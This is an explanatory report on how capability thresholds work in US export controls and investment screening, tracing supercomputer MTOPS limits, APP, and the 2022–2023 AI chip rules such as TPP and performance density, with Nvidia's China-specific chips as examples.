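# Capability thresholds in export controls and outbound investment screening

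## What a capability threshold is and which rules use one

A capability threshold is a measured level of performance above which a government rule applies to an item, an AI model or an investment. Most thresholds are in export controls, which restrict what firms may send abroad. Since January 2025 the United States has also used thresholds to restrict what its investors may fund in China. The measured performance is a proxy for what the government is worried about, which is harder to measure. For example, regulators can't tell from a graphics card whether it will end up in a weapons laboratory, so they use its speed, which they can work out from the data sheet.

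Two cards from the American chip designer Nvidia show what happens near the line. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, set a limit of 4,800 on a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed weighted by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for gamers, scores 5,286, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia launches China-specific RTX 4090D Dragon GPU*. A seller therefore needs a licence to ship it to China, and under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) officials review such applications with a presumption of denial. Nvidia then brought out the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower version that comes in under the limit, and PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* explains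 that Nvidia can sell this one there. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China* raises the obvious question: if the card is 12% slower, why wouldn't a Chinese data centre just buy 12% more of them? (Closer to 14%, strictly, but the point stands.)

In January 2025, Nvidia again designed a graphics card to fall just under the limit. For the RTX 5090D, it cut the AI speed of its new flagship by 29% and left the graphics hardware unchanged, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025). The card's reported score was 4,750, which is 50 points under the limit. Designing a card this way is risky because the government can change the limit afterwards. Soon after the launch, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps GeForce RTX 5090 DD For China As Export-Compliant Model* relayed reports that Nvidia was asking card makers to stop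 selling the 5090D in China.

### Licences, lists and letters

A licence requirement means that a firm must ask the government's permission before exporting. The exporter describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS and other agencies then approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which sets the officials' default answer. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that default for chips that score below 21,000 and exchange data with their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200. Exports of these chips to China still need a licence, but officials now judge each application on its merits, provided the exporter certifies, among other things, that the sales will not delay American orders. BIS expected about 100 more applications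 a year, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A threshold can therefore determine either whether a firm needs a licence or how likely it is to get one.

The most familiar legal form of a capability threshold is the control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and describes an item by its technical properties. Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under ECCN 3A090. An exporter checks the item against the list and the destination against a table of countries, and the result doesn't depend on who the buyer is.

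An end-use control starts from the buyer or the purpose. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains, for example, that an advanced chip needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Such a rule depends on what the exporter knows. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control on rented computing power that BIS introduced in November 2026 applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre serving Chinese companies above a certain volume. An exporter can read a chip's speed off a data sheet but has to investigate who will rent time on it, and may get that wrong in good faith.

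BIS can also bypass general rules by sending one company a confidential "is-informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for certain exports. Such a letter need not include a threshold. The one that the AI developer Anthropic received in June 2026 applied the requirement to two AI models by name. That letter also relied on the concept of a deemed export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a company that gives a foreign citizen controlled technology inside the United States may legally count as having exported it to the country that person comes from. This applies only if the company "releases" the technology, and BIS has held in the past that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release.

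None of these instruments covers investment. An American fund can back a Chinese AI company without any controlled item crossing a border, and as well as money it can provide management advice, introductions to customers and engineers, and a reputation that reassures later investors. Outbound investment screening exists to cover that gap. Under the US programme, which the Treasury Department runs, some deals are illegal and others are legal but must be reported within 30 days of completion. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the programme covers joint ventures and loans that carry a share of profits or a right to appoint directors, but not purchases of shares on a stock exchange. This scope fits the rationale fairly well. Share purchases are presumably excluded because a small shareholder in a listed company gives it no advice or introductions. For AI, the rule identifies prohibited deals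 partly by the system's purpose and partly by how much computation was used to train it. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to write new regulations by March 2027.

### The parts of a threshold

A threshold consists of a metric, a number, a unit it applies to, and a procedure for changing it. The unit matters at least as much as the number, which public argument tends to focus on, because the unit determines which workaround is easy. The limit of 4,800 TPP applies to a single chip, so the easy workaround is to buy more chips. The November 2026 rule applies to a data centre and sets its limit at 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, equal to 2,500 chips at 4,800 each. The easy workaround there would be to split the work between two buildings, so BIS adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*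 (2025), which the government never enforced and has since rescinded, used other units. It controlled the trained parameters of certain AI models and capped how many chips whole countries could import.

Because a threshold is a fixed number, it has to be reviewed regularly as technology advances. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of supercomputer controls funded by the Commerce Department, criticized the government for putting off reviews until industry pressure became intense, and urged a review at least every twelve months. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, recount that when presidents loosened controls by raising the computer limits, members of Congress objected that nobody had given them a clear assessment of the security consequences. When BIS tightened its rules in 2022, companies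 objected to the lack of warning. BIS answered that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers that long to stockpile.

The metric itself can measure two quantities that are easy to confuse. Operations per second describe how fast a chip or computer works. Total operations describe how much work somebody has done with it, and for an AI model that total is its training compute. The two are related by simple multiplication:

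total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time × share of peak speed achieved

If 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of peak, they complete about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Chips half as fast reach the same total in 200 days, or in 100 days if there are 2,000 of them. A limit on chip speed therefore makes a given amount of computation slower and more expensive to obtain, but does not cap the amount.

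Training compute measures an *input* to a model, and a chip's score measures the *performance of a product*. A government could also set a threshold on *demonstrated ability*, meaning what a system has done in a test. One example from Goodman and colleagues that would suit such a rule is breaking a then-standard encryption key within 24 hours, after which the answer loses much of its military value. Ability is the closest of the three to what governments care about, but it is the hardest to regulate because the system must already exist, somebody must design and run the tests, and an unskilled tester will miss things. A company can count inputs in advance, but a threshold on inputs becomes outdated as software improves. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing power needed for any given military task falls over the years, so a number that once marked a dangerous capability ends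 up too high.

### Three levels to compare

The same study offers the clearest method for choosing the threshold. It starts from three premises: some important security problems require powerful computers, some hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. The policy is unjustified if either of the first two is false, and unworkable if the third is.

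A valid threshold for computers has to lie between two levels. The lower is the level of foreign availability, which is the most powerful machine that a restricted country can make for itself or buy despite the rules. A limit set below this level fails and damages the government's credibility. Personal computers were a clear example, because dozens of vendors sold millions of them every year to customers nobody could trace. The upper is the level of military usefulness, which is the least computing power with which an engineer or a commander can do the job. A limit set above this level leaves dangerous machines uncontrolled.

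For mid-1995 they put foreign availability at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the official measure at the time) and expected it to climb quickly. They found one cluster of military research uses from about 7,000 and another, of battlefield and operational uses, from about 10,000. Reading from low performance on the left to high on the right:

- **Mid-1995:** freely obtainable machines (up to 5,000) → *room for a threshold* → research uses (7,000) → operational uses (10,000)
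- **1997, forecast:** research uses (7,000) → freely obtainable machines (up to 7,500) → *room for a threshold* → operational uses (10,000)
- **2000, forecast:** research uses (7,000) → operational uses (10,000) → freely obtainable machines (past 16,000)

On the last line, no good threshold exists for either cluster, because any limit low enough to cover those uses is too low to enforce. A government can still publish a limit that exporters must comply with, but it will not deny anyone the computing for those tasks. New uses may appear at higher performance levels. Stanford's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable at the end of the 1990s but much weaker, since it had become hard to find uses that strongly satisfied all three premises.

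The third level is the one at which the home industry needs to sell. Goodman and colleagues thought the higher of two enforceable limits could be reasonable if many ordinary customers and only a few military uses lie between them, because the extra sales might outweigh the loss to security. Raising the limit is a bad trade if there are few customers and many military uses in between. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, made a similar commercial argument for the H200 in 2026, saying that selling the chip to China under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem," as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

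The three levels are not independent. A strict limit gives the restricted country a reason to build its own machines and gives foreign competitors a protected market, so the control itself can increase foreign availability. *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, by a former Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, argues from history and basic economics that controls by one country alone eventually become ineffective, even if some are warranted. But an imperfect control may still force a rival to pay more, wait longer and use worse machines. Goodman and colleagues counted that as a real gain, though they thought it shrank quickly once a machine became easy to get. Much of the dispute over AI chips is about how large this gain is, which is an empirical question.

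### Two kinds of error

Because a threshold is a proxy, it will misclassify some cases. A false positive is a harmless export that the rule catches, such as an RTX 4090 sold to a teenager in Chengdu for gaming. Companies also create false positives when they find a rule unclear and withhold lawful sales to be safe, a concern commenters raised with BIS about its 2022 rule. Exemptions are one remedy for false positives. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

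A false negative is a dangerous export that the rule allows. A hall full of RTX 4090Ds might be one. Other false negatives occur because the metric measures the wrong thing. Goodman and colleagues found that military command systems depended heavily on communication between computers, which a processing-power score barely measures. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a government has to find a better metric or consider the buyer as well as the item.

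Nobody can count either error without first saying what the rule is meant to prevent, and "strategic capability" has meant several things. It can mean the ability to design a particular weapon, for which computing power is only one ingredient and often not the scarce one. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer. Strategic capability can also mean a lead in general-purpose AI. This is closer to the stated aim of the November 2026 rule, which is to prevent companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. The level that matters is then relative and rises whenever the leading models improve.

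Capability can also mean the total computing power a state can deploy. BIS wrote in January 2026 that its conditions on chip sales were partly meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. A limit on the speed of each chip cannot do that, because a country can buy more of the permitted chips, so the rule also caps shipments of a chip to China at half of what customers in the United States have received.

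## Supercomputer export limits from the Cold War to 2006

The first limits on exported computing power came from the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which the United States and its allies founded in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. They had little trouble controlling supercomputers at first because, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain, only a few existed and American firms had made almost all of them.

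CoCom did not cover supercomputer sales to countries outside the Communist bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, agreed to coordinate those sales. In 1992 the US Commerce Department treated any machine of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. A year later the United States wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the agency that later became BIS, adopted the Japanese figure and noted that the United States was still seeking 2,000.

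CoCom broke up in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods and tell each other what they have sold, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and may approve a sale that another has refused. Russia joined, although American rules still treated it as a country of concern.

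### Scoring a computer

MTOPS was the unit of a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP), which the United States used from 1991 to 2006. An exporter worked it out in three steps:

1. For each arithmetic unit in the computer, find the rate R, in millions of operations per second.
2. Adjust R for word length, which is the number of bits in the numbers that the unit works on. The result is the unit's theoretical performance: TP = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96).
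3. Combine the units: CTP = TP₁ + c₂TP₂ + c₃TP₃ + …, where TP₁ is the fastest unit and each c is a discount that depends on how the units share memory.

The adjustment equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. A unit that completes 600 million 64-bit operations a second therefore scores 600, and one that completes 600 million 32-bit operations a second scores 400. If the 64-bit unit can also split in half to do two 32-bit operations at once, it completes 1,200 million 32-bit operations a second and its score rises to 800, although it is no faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that most weapons simulation needs. Chipmakers added this kind of feature to ordinary processors in the late 1990s to speed up video and games.

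The discount in the third step was small. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists scores that manufacturers gave the agency for real machines. One 550-megahertz Intel Xeon processor scored 1,283. Each additional processor added about 1,100, so a machine with eight scored 1,283 + 7 × 1,100 = 8,983.

The MTOPS formula left out how fast a computer fetches data from memory and how fast its parts communicate. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, academics and industry engineers found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS score by a factor of two, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). They still thought MTOPS was adequate for a single computer, but by 2000 hardly anyone in government or industry agreed.

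### Four tiers and a moving limit

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers based on their records on weapons proliferation, their relations with the United States and the risk that they would pass computers on.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
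| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users, above 7,000 for anyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Always, with refusal the norm |

The two figures for tier 3 made sense only if sellers could tell military buyers from civilian ones, and they often couldn't or didn't. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers after Washington had refused to license such sales, and Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiation. A computer from the American firm Sun Microsystems was found at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence.

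In a defence act of November 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The act also required the government to check on the computers after delivery. In the testimony *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, GAO director Westin (2001) counted 3,764 notices up to September 2000. Commerce told the exporters to apply for a licence in 204 of those cases, and 165 of the applications ended without one. The checks after delivery fell behind because the Chinese government decided when American inspectors could visit, and more than 700 were overdue by January 2002.

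Meanwhile the limit for tier 3 kept rising. The table lists each increase, the argument for it, and the military work that American users were doing on computers of that power. The examples of military work are from McLoughlin and Fergusson, who drew them from the Stanford studies.

| Announced | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) | Basis for the number | Military uses newly below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
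| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Stanford's 1995 study | Strike aircraft design, antisubmarine sensors (4,000 to 6,000) |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Four- and eight-processor Intel machines expected in mid-2000 | Modelling shallow water for submarine design (8,000 to 9,000) |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Mass-market processors expected within six months | Turbulence around aircraft (15,500 to 17,500) |
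| August 2000 | 28,000 for all | An eight-processor machine expected in early 2001 | Nuclear blast simulation (10,457 to 21,125), target recognition (from 24,000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Linked computers expected by the end of 2001 | 3D simulation for nuclear weapons (46,000 to 76,000) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A 32-processor Intel server expected in early 2002 | Signal processing for towed sonar arrays (from 120,000) |

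The limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1993 to 190,000 in 2002, a 974-fold increase, and most of the rise came in the last two years. Some increase was unavoidable. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the limits of January 1996, Chinese military buyers would have needed an American licence for any of these desktops, and civilian buyers in China would have needed one for the faster models. But the 2002 limit was still 16 to 32 times a desktop's score, so faster desktops alone do not explain it.

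### Which of the two bounds set the limit

Under Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's framework, each of these limits is worth keeping only if it falls between the computing performance the government cannot control (the lower bound) and the performance important military work requires (the upper bound).

Their 1998 follow-up examined in more detail what makes a computer hard to control. Small, cheap machines that thousands of customers buy through resellers are harder to trace than machines the maker must install and service. Control is also harder if the owner can buy a modest computer and add processors later, or if a foreign company outside the control system sells something comparable. They thought the United States was well placed on foreign competition, because American companies and their partners dominated the market for mid-range and high-end machines, with Japan the only serious exception.

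The upper bound is less certain than the table suggests. The table lists the performance of the computers people used, and engineers tend to use the fastest machine they can afford, so some of the work could have been done more slowly on less powerful computers. In 1999 the administration went further, telling Congress that there was no performance level below which a computer was useless for significant military purposes. If that is right, there is no upper bound, and the choice of a limit depends entirely on what the government can control.

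In practice the government did set the limit that way. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) describes the principle as setting levels "just above" what risky buyers can get from non-American sources. Defense Department officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 was likewise based on the market and the prospects for control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs, so by the Stanford test very little was left above the limit to protect.

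### The audits

A 1997 act of Congress required the president to submit a report justifying each increase in the computer export limit. The report had to cover how far other countries could supply computers between the old and new limits, all the militarily significant uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on American national security. GAO audited the justifications for five increases between 1999 and 2002 and found none of them adequate.

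All five justifications left out the effect on national security. In 1999 the administration wrote instead about the importance of a healthy American computer industry, which the armed forces depended on. In 2000 it said that most of the restricted countries had little experience with military applications and were unlikely to divert computers to them. Officials had based this on the 1998 Stanford study, but the study said it could not determine which countries could use such machines productively, because the government had provided few answers. In justifying 190,000 MTOPS, the administration said that the computers would be of little value to countries without experience using them. It did not discuss China and Russia, which its reports in 2000 had described as having the necessary expertise.

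On military uses, the omissions are easy to count. The report of August 2000 mentioned 22, while the Stanford study that officials had in front of them listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. Five months later the White House raised the limit to 85,000 without telling Congress that this covered all but four of the 194 uses in the study. (Defense officials afterwards suggested that the true number of uses was between 300 and 500.)

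GAO also found that the administration was wrong about availability, the only subject it had taken seriously. The administration's 1999 report cited German and Japanese manufacturers as evidence of foreign supply, although both countries had export controls similar to America's. It also implied that owners could easily expand their computers to eight processors, but three of the largest sellers told GAO that customers had to return to the company for the upgrade.

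The worst case was the increase to 190,000, which GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined. A computer industry coalition had asked for the change in August 2001. Industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely sold in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take the sales if the limit stayed where it was. In the spring of 2002, GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only Unisys was making the server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because there was little software or demand for such a machine. Commerce could have formally studied foreign availability but had not. Officials first explained that industry had made its case informally, and later that the department lacked the resources.

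GAO also doubted that the old limit was costing American companies much. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, six for China. Japan sold no computers of that class to China, Russia or India that year. Tier 3 countries had also been a small market earlier, receiving about 6% of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997. The industry's argument was mainly about future sales, especially to China, which it described to officials as the important long-term market.

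### Clusters

Commerce had a better argument for raising the limit than the one in the president's report: anyone could buy a few dozen ordinary computers, network them into a cluster and divide a large calculation among them. By May 1999 engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the civilian limit for China was 7,000. One such cluster was running at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. In December 2000 GAO itself concluded that the control system was ineffective, because it restricted individual machines but did not stop people from linking unrestricted ones.

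How well a cluster could replace a supercomputer was disputed. The State Department held that clusters were functionally equivalent in the great majority of applications. It pointed out that weapons design doesn't need answers in real time, so a slower machine only delays the work slightly. The US nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving to networks of ordinary workstations. The department also observed that some of the restricted countries might be among the best at writing the software clusters needed.

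A Defense Department study of October 2001 found, to the contrary, that clusters did not match the overall performance of the best American supercomputers, and that their existence abroad did not justify lifting controls on every class of machine. Some calculations cannot be divided into parts that run separately, and some battlefield tasks need an answer too quickly for the parts to keep exchanging results over a network. Even when a cluster can do the job, its owners may have to schedule the work and move the data by hand, because no vendor supplies the software. The department was divided, however. Its offices for science and technology and for technology security policy thought that restricted countries could already build clusters beyond 190,000 MTOPS, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that those countries still faced serious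 obstacles.

Most of this disagreement is about which task the computers would be used for, and State had the stronger case on nuclear weapons design, the task that worried Congress most. Nobody supplied a good estimate of how much extra time or money a country needed if the limit forced it to build a cluster. The closest was a February 2000 analysis from Livermore, which found that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers, and that linking the machines added 10% to 30% to their price. Livermore added that labour-intensive operation would be less of a burden in India and China, where skilled workers were plentiful and cheap.

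In its reply to the 2002 audit, Commerce conceded that the market for large servers had not developed as quickly as expected. But it quoted GAO's own statements about clusters and argued that effective controls had to reflect the computing power people could assemble, which the law's three static tests did not address. It also rejected GAO's complaint that the government was still using an outdated measure, because Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 act and officials were not free to drop it. GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to run, and that raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS let restricted countries avoid those drawbacks. The administration had not done the analysis the law required, as GAO said, but Commerce was right that a better analysis would not have made clusters controllable.

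Ordinary computers working together also helped to undermine export limits on encryption. An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s American companies could readily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, or about a trillion possibilities, so many sold a weaker version abroad. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. The government had just begun to let companies export 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possibilities, if they promised to build in a way of recovering the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By then, foreign programmers were distributing stronger encryption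 than Americans could export. In January 2000 Commerce dropped the key-length limit for most commercial products but kept a one-time technical review.

### Adjusted peak performance

The government kept a threshold for computers but changed what the threshold measured. By 2000, advisers had considered several replacements for MTOPS. Counting processors would have been simple, but engineers could not agree on what a processor was. A standard speed test would have been closer to real performance, but the result changed with the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any particular test. Restricting the network equipment used in clusters looked impractical because factories all over the world made it.

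The eventual choice was adjusted peak performance (APP). The Wassenaar members adopted it in December 2005, and BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law the following April. In 2002 the State Department had told GAO that Wassenaar partners would never accept a metric of roughly this kind. In the event they accepted it unanimously. The formula is

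APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is the number of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications that a processor can complete per second, in trillions. Floating-point numbers are the kind that scientific calculations use. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. BIS described the 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two kinds compared on real applications. The unit is the weighted teraflop, and the new limit was 0.75.

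BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates scores for several machines. An Opteron processor from the American company AMD, running at 2.6 gigahertz and completing two operations per cycle, has an R of 0.0052 and scores 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156. A server with four of them scores 0.00624. A cluster of a thousand such servers connected by ordinary Ethernet cable still scores 0.00624, because the rule does not add up computers on standard networks. (The November 2026 rule on rented computing power does add linked data centres together.) The American manufacturer Cray built its XT3 supercomputer from similar Opterons on a network of its own design, so the rule counts every processor. A 1,024-processor XT3 scores 1.6, more than twice the limit. Cray's vector machine, the X1E, reaches the limit with only 47 processors.

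APP solved two problems with the old measure, MTOPS. MTOPS had given credit for operations on short numbers, which overstated the scientific performance of ordinary processors by as much as a factor of two, and it had underrated vector machines. APP was also easier to calculate, usually from a public data sheet. It left the clustering problem unsolved. BIS acknowledged that Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and it gave up trying to limit them. The controls still covered a small class of expensive, specially ordered machines whose makers generally knew their customers. By the Stanford framework, it was sensible to focus on this part of the market, where a limit could still work.

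While reviewing the regulations for the change, BIS found a provision that still used a 500 MTOPS figure from 1993. Officials had overlooked it each time they raised the main limit.

APP also gives a score of zero to any processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, however fast it is. This limitation mattered little in 2006, but the chips that later trained AI models did most of their calculations on much shorter numbers.

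## The first AI chip thresholds, October 2022 to October 2023

In October 2022 BIS gave AI chips their own control list entry, 3A090, with a score that counts the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI training mostly uses. BIS also put new controls on computers containing such chips and on some of the equipment used to make the chips.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". He said the previous "sliding scale" policy, under which the country tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, no longer fitted the strategic environment. BIS later described its October controls as consistent with the new policy.

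If the aim is to stay two generations ahead, the limit has to rise as technology improves. The limit for computers rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 29 by the time of the AI chip rule, and was about to rise to 70. BIS can instead seek the largest possible lead by leaving the limit unchanged and letting the gap widen. The new speed limit of 4,800 was 96% of the score of Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, but only 30% of the score of its 2022 successor, the H100. If the best chips kept tripling in speed every two years, the fastest chip below the limit would have about a tenth of the leader's speed by 2024 and a thirtieth by 2026.

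The new aim doesn't help determine how low to set the threshold, since every cut widens the lead. BIS had two reasons to limit how far it lowered the threshold. It wanted to avoid interfering unduly with trade, and it was targeting "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but nobody manufactured in China. The second reason amounts to the Stanford studies' foreign availability test, which no fixed threshold can meet indefinitely, because Chinese factories improve too. BIS promised to review its thresholds regularly. One commenter doubted that the United States could keep a large lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies.

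### A speed limit and a transfer limit

Under the October 2022 test, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

- a speed of 4,800 or more, counted as trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more to and from other chips, not counting memory

According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the control applied only to China at first and left out deemed exports, so an American company could still share the technology with a Chinese engineer in California. Gupta and Reddie observed in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (2023) that the limits matched the A100 almost exactly.

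The transfer limit made some sense because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Companies train them on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip with slow links is less useful for this. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by getting below just one of the limits. Its A800 kept the A100's computing speed but cut the transfer rate from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The H800 likewise kept the H100's computing speed but cut the transfer rate from 900 to 400.

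An example with invented but plausible figures shows how little the slower links delayed training. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 of exchanging results. With the A800's slower links, the exchange takes 15 milliseconds, so the step takes 115 instead of 110. The H800's link speed was cut further, which would make a similar step about 11% longer. If Nvidia had cut the arithmetic speed by a third instead, the step would have taken 160 milliseconds. Engineers can also avoid much of the delay by having the chips calculate while the data moves.

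A year later BIS concluded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the transfer test from 3A090, although in the same document it assured a commenter that it was keeping it. (A transfer test does survive in a minor entry for much weaker chips.)

The transfer limit had another gap. The American company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 123 times as many cores as an A100 and 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory. When one chip does all the work, the speed of its links to other chips hardly matters. Gupta and Reddie reported that Cerebras could export this chip without a licence. After BIS dropped the transfer test, slow links no longer exempted a fast chip from the rule.

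### The October 2023 test

Companies had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation", so two engineers could score the same chip differently. BIS agreed. It considered publishing a practitioner's guide, as it had in 2006, but decided to rewrite the score instead. The new version is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and training an AI model consists mostly of these steps. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts, and if it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. The exporter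 uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, but ignores claims for sparse matrices, for which Nvidia advertises double the speed because its chips skip some of the zeros.

The second measure was new:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only processing silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), this usually means silicon made with a process of 16 nanometres or below. Memory stacked beside the processor doesn't count.

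BIS combined the two measures with a question about the chip's market:

| Type of chip | TPP | Density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with refusal the norm |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with refusal the norm |
| Data centre | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| Data centre | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
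| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Notify BIS first |
| Any other combination | | | No licence under this entry |

A seller who must notify BIS sends in the details and waits up to 25 days. If BIS objects, the seller has to apply for an ordinary licence. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year and only 200 extra licence applications.

*All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans 2023), a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, lists scores for most of the chips below. The scores for the RTX 4090 and H20 follow from Nvidia's published specifications. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, so they already include the formula's factor of 2.

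| Chip | Speed × bit length | TPP | Density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Licence |
| AMD MI250 | 362 × 16 | 5,792 | 3.76 | Licence |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notice |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 × 16 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Licence |
| Nvidia L40 | 362 × 8 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Notice |
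| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither |
| Nvidia V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Neither |

The A100 and H100 exceed both limits for a full licence. The new test also covers the A800, which has the same scores as the A100, and the H800, which exceeds both limits as the H100 does. Google's chip has a total processing performance below 4,800 but needs a licence because of its performance density.

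Nvidia designed the H20 after the new rule came out, and it scores 32 points below the 2,400 limit. Its density also has to be under 3.2. Nvidia achieved this by switching off much of a chip the size of the H100, which works because disabled silicon still counts as area. A data-centre chip that scores just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of silicon to escape the rule, which is close to the largest size that chip factories can print in one piece. Chips of that size are expensive to make because a single flaw can ruin one. Goujon and Kleinhans estimate that 20 random defects on a wafer would spoil 30% of A100s but only 3% of a small phone processor.

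Goujon and Kleinhans read the revision as a message to chip designers not to bother making special versions for China, since later rules would restrict those too. AMD had been considering such a chip, and in their judgment the new rule ended that. Nvidia went ahead with the H20, which the government restricted in April 2025.

### Why BIS added density

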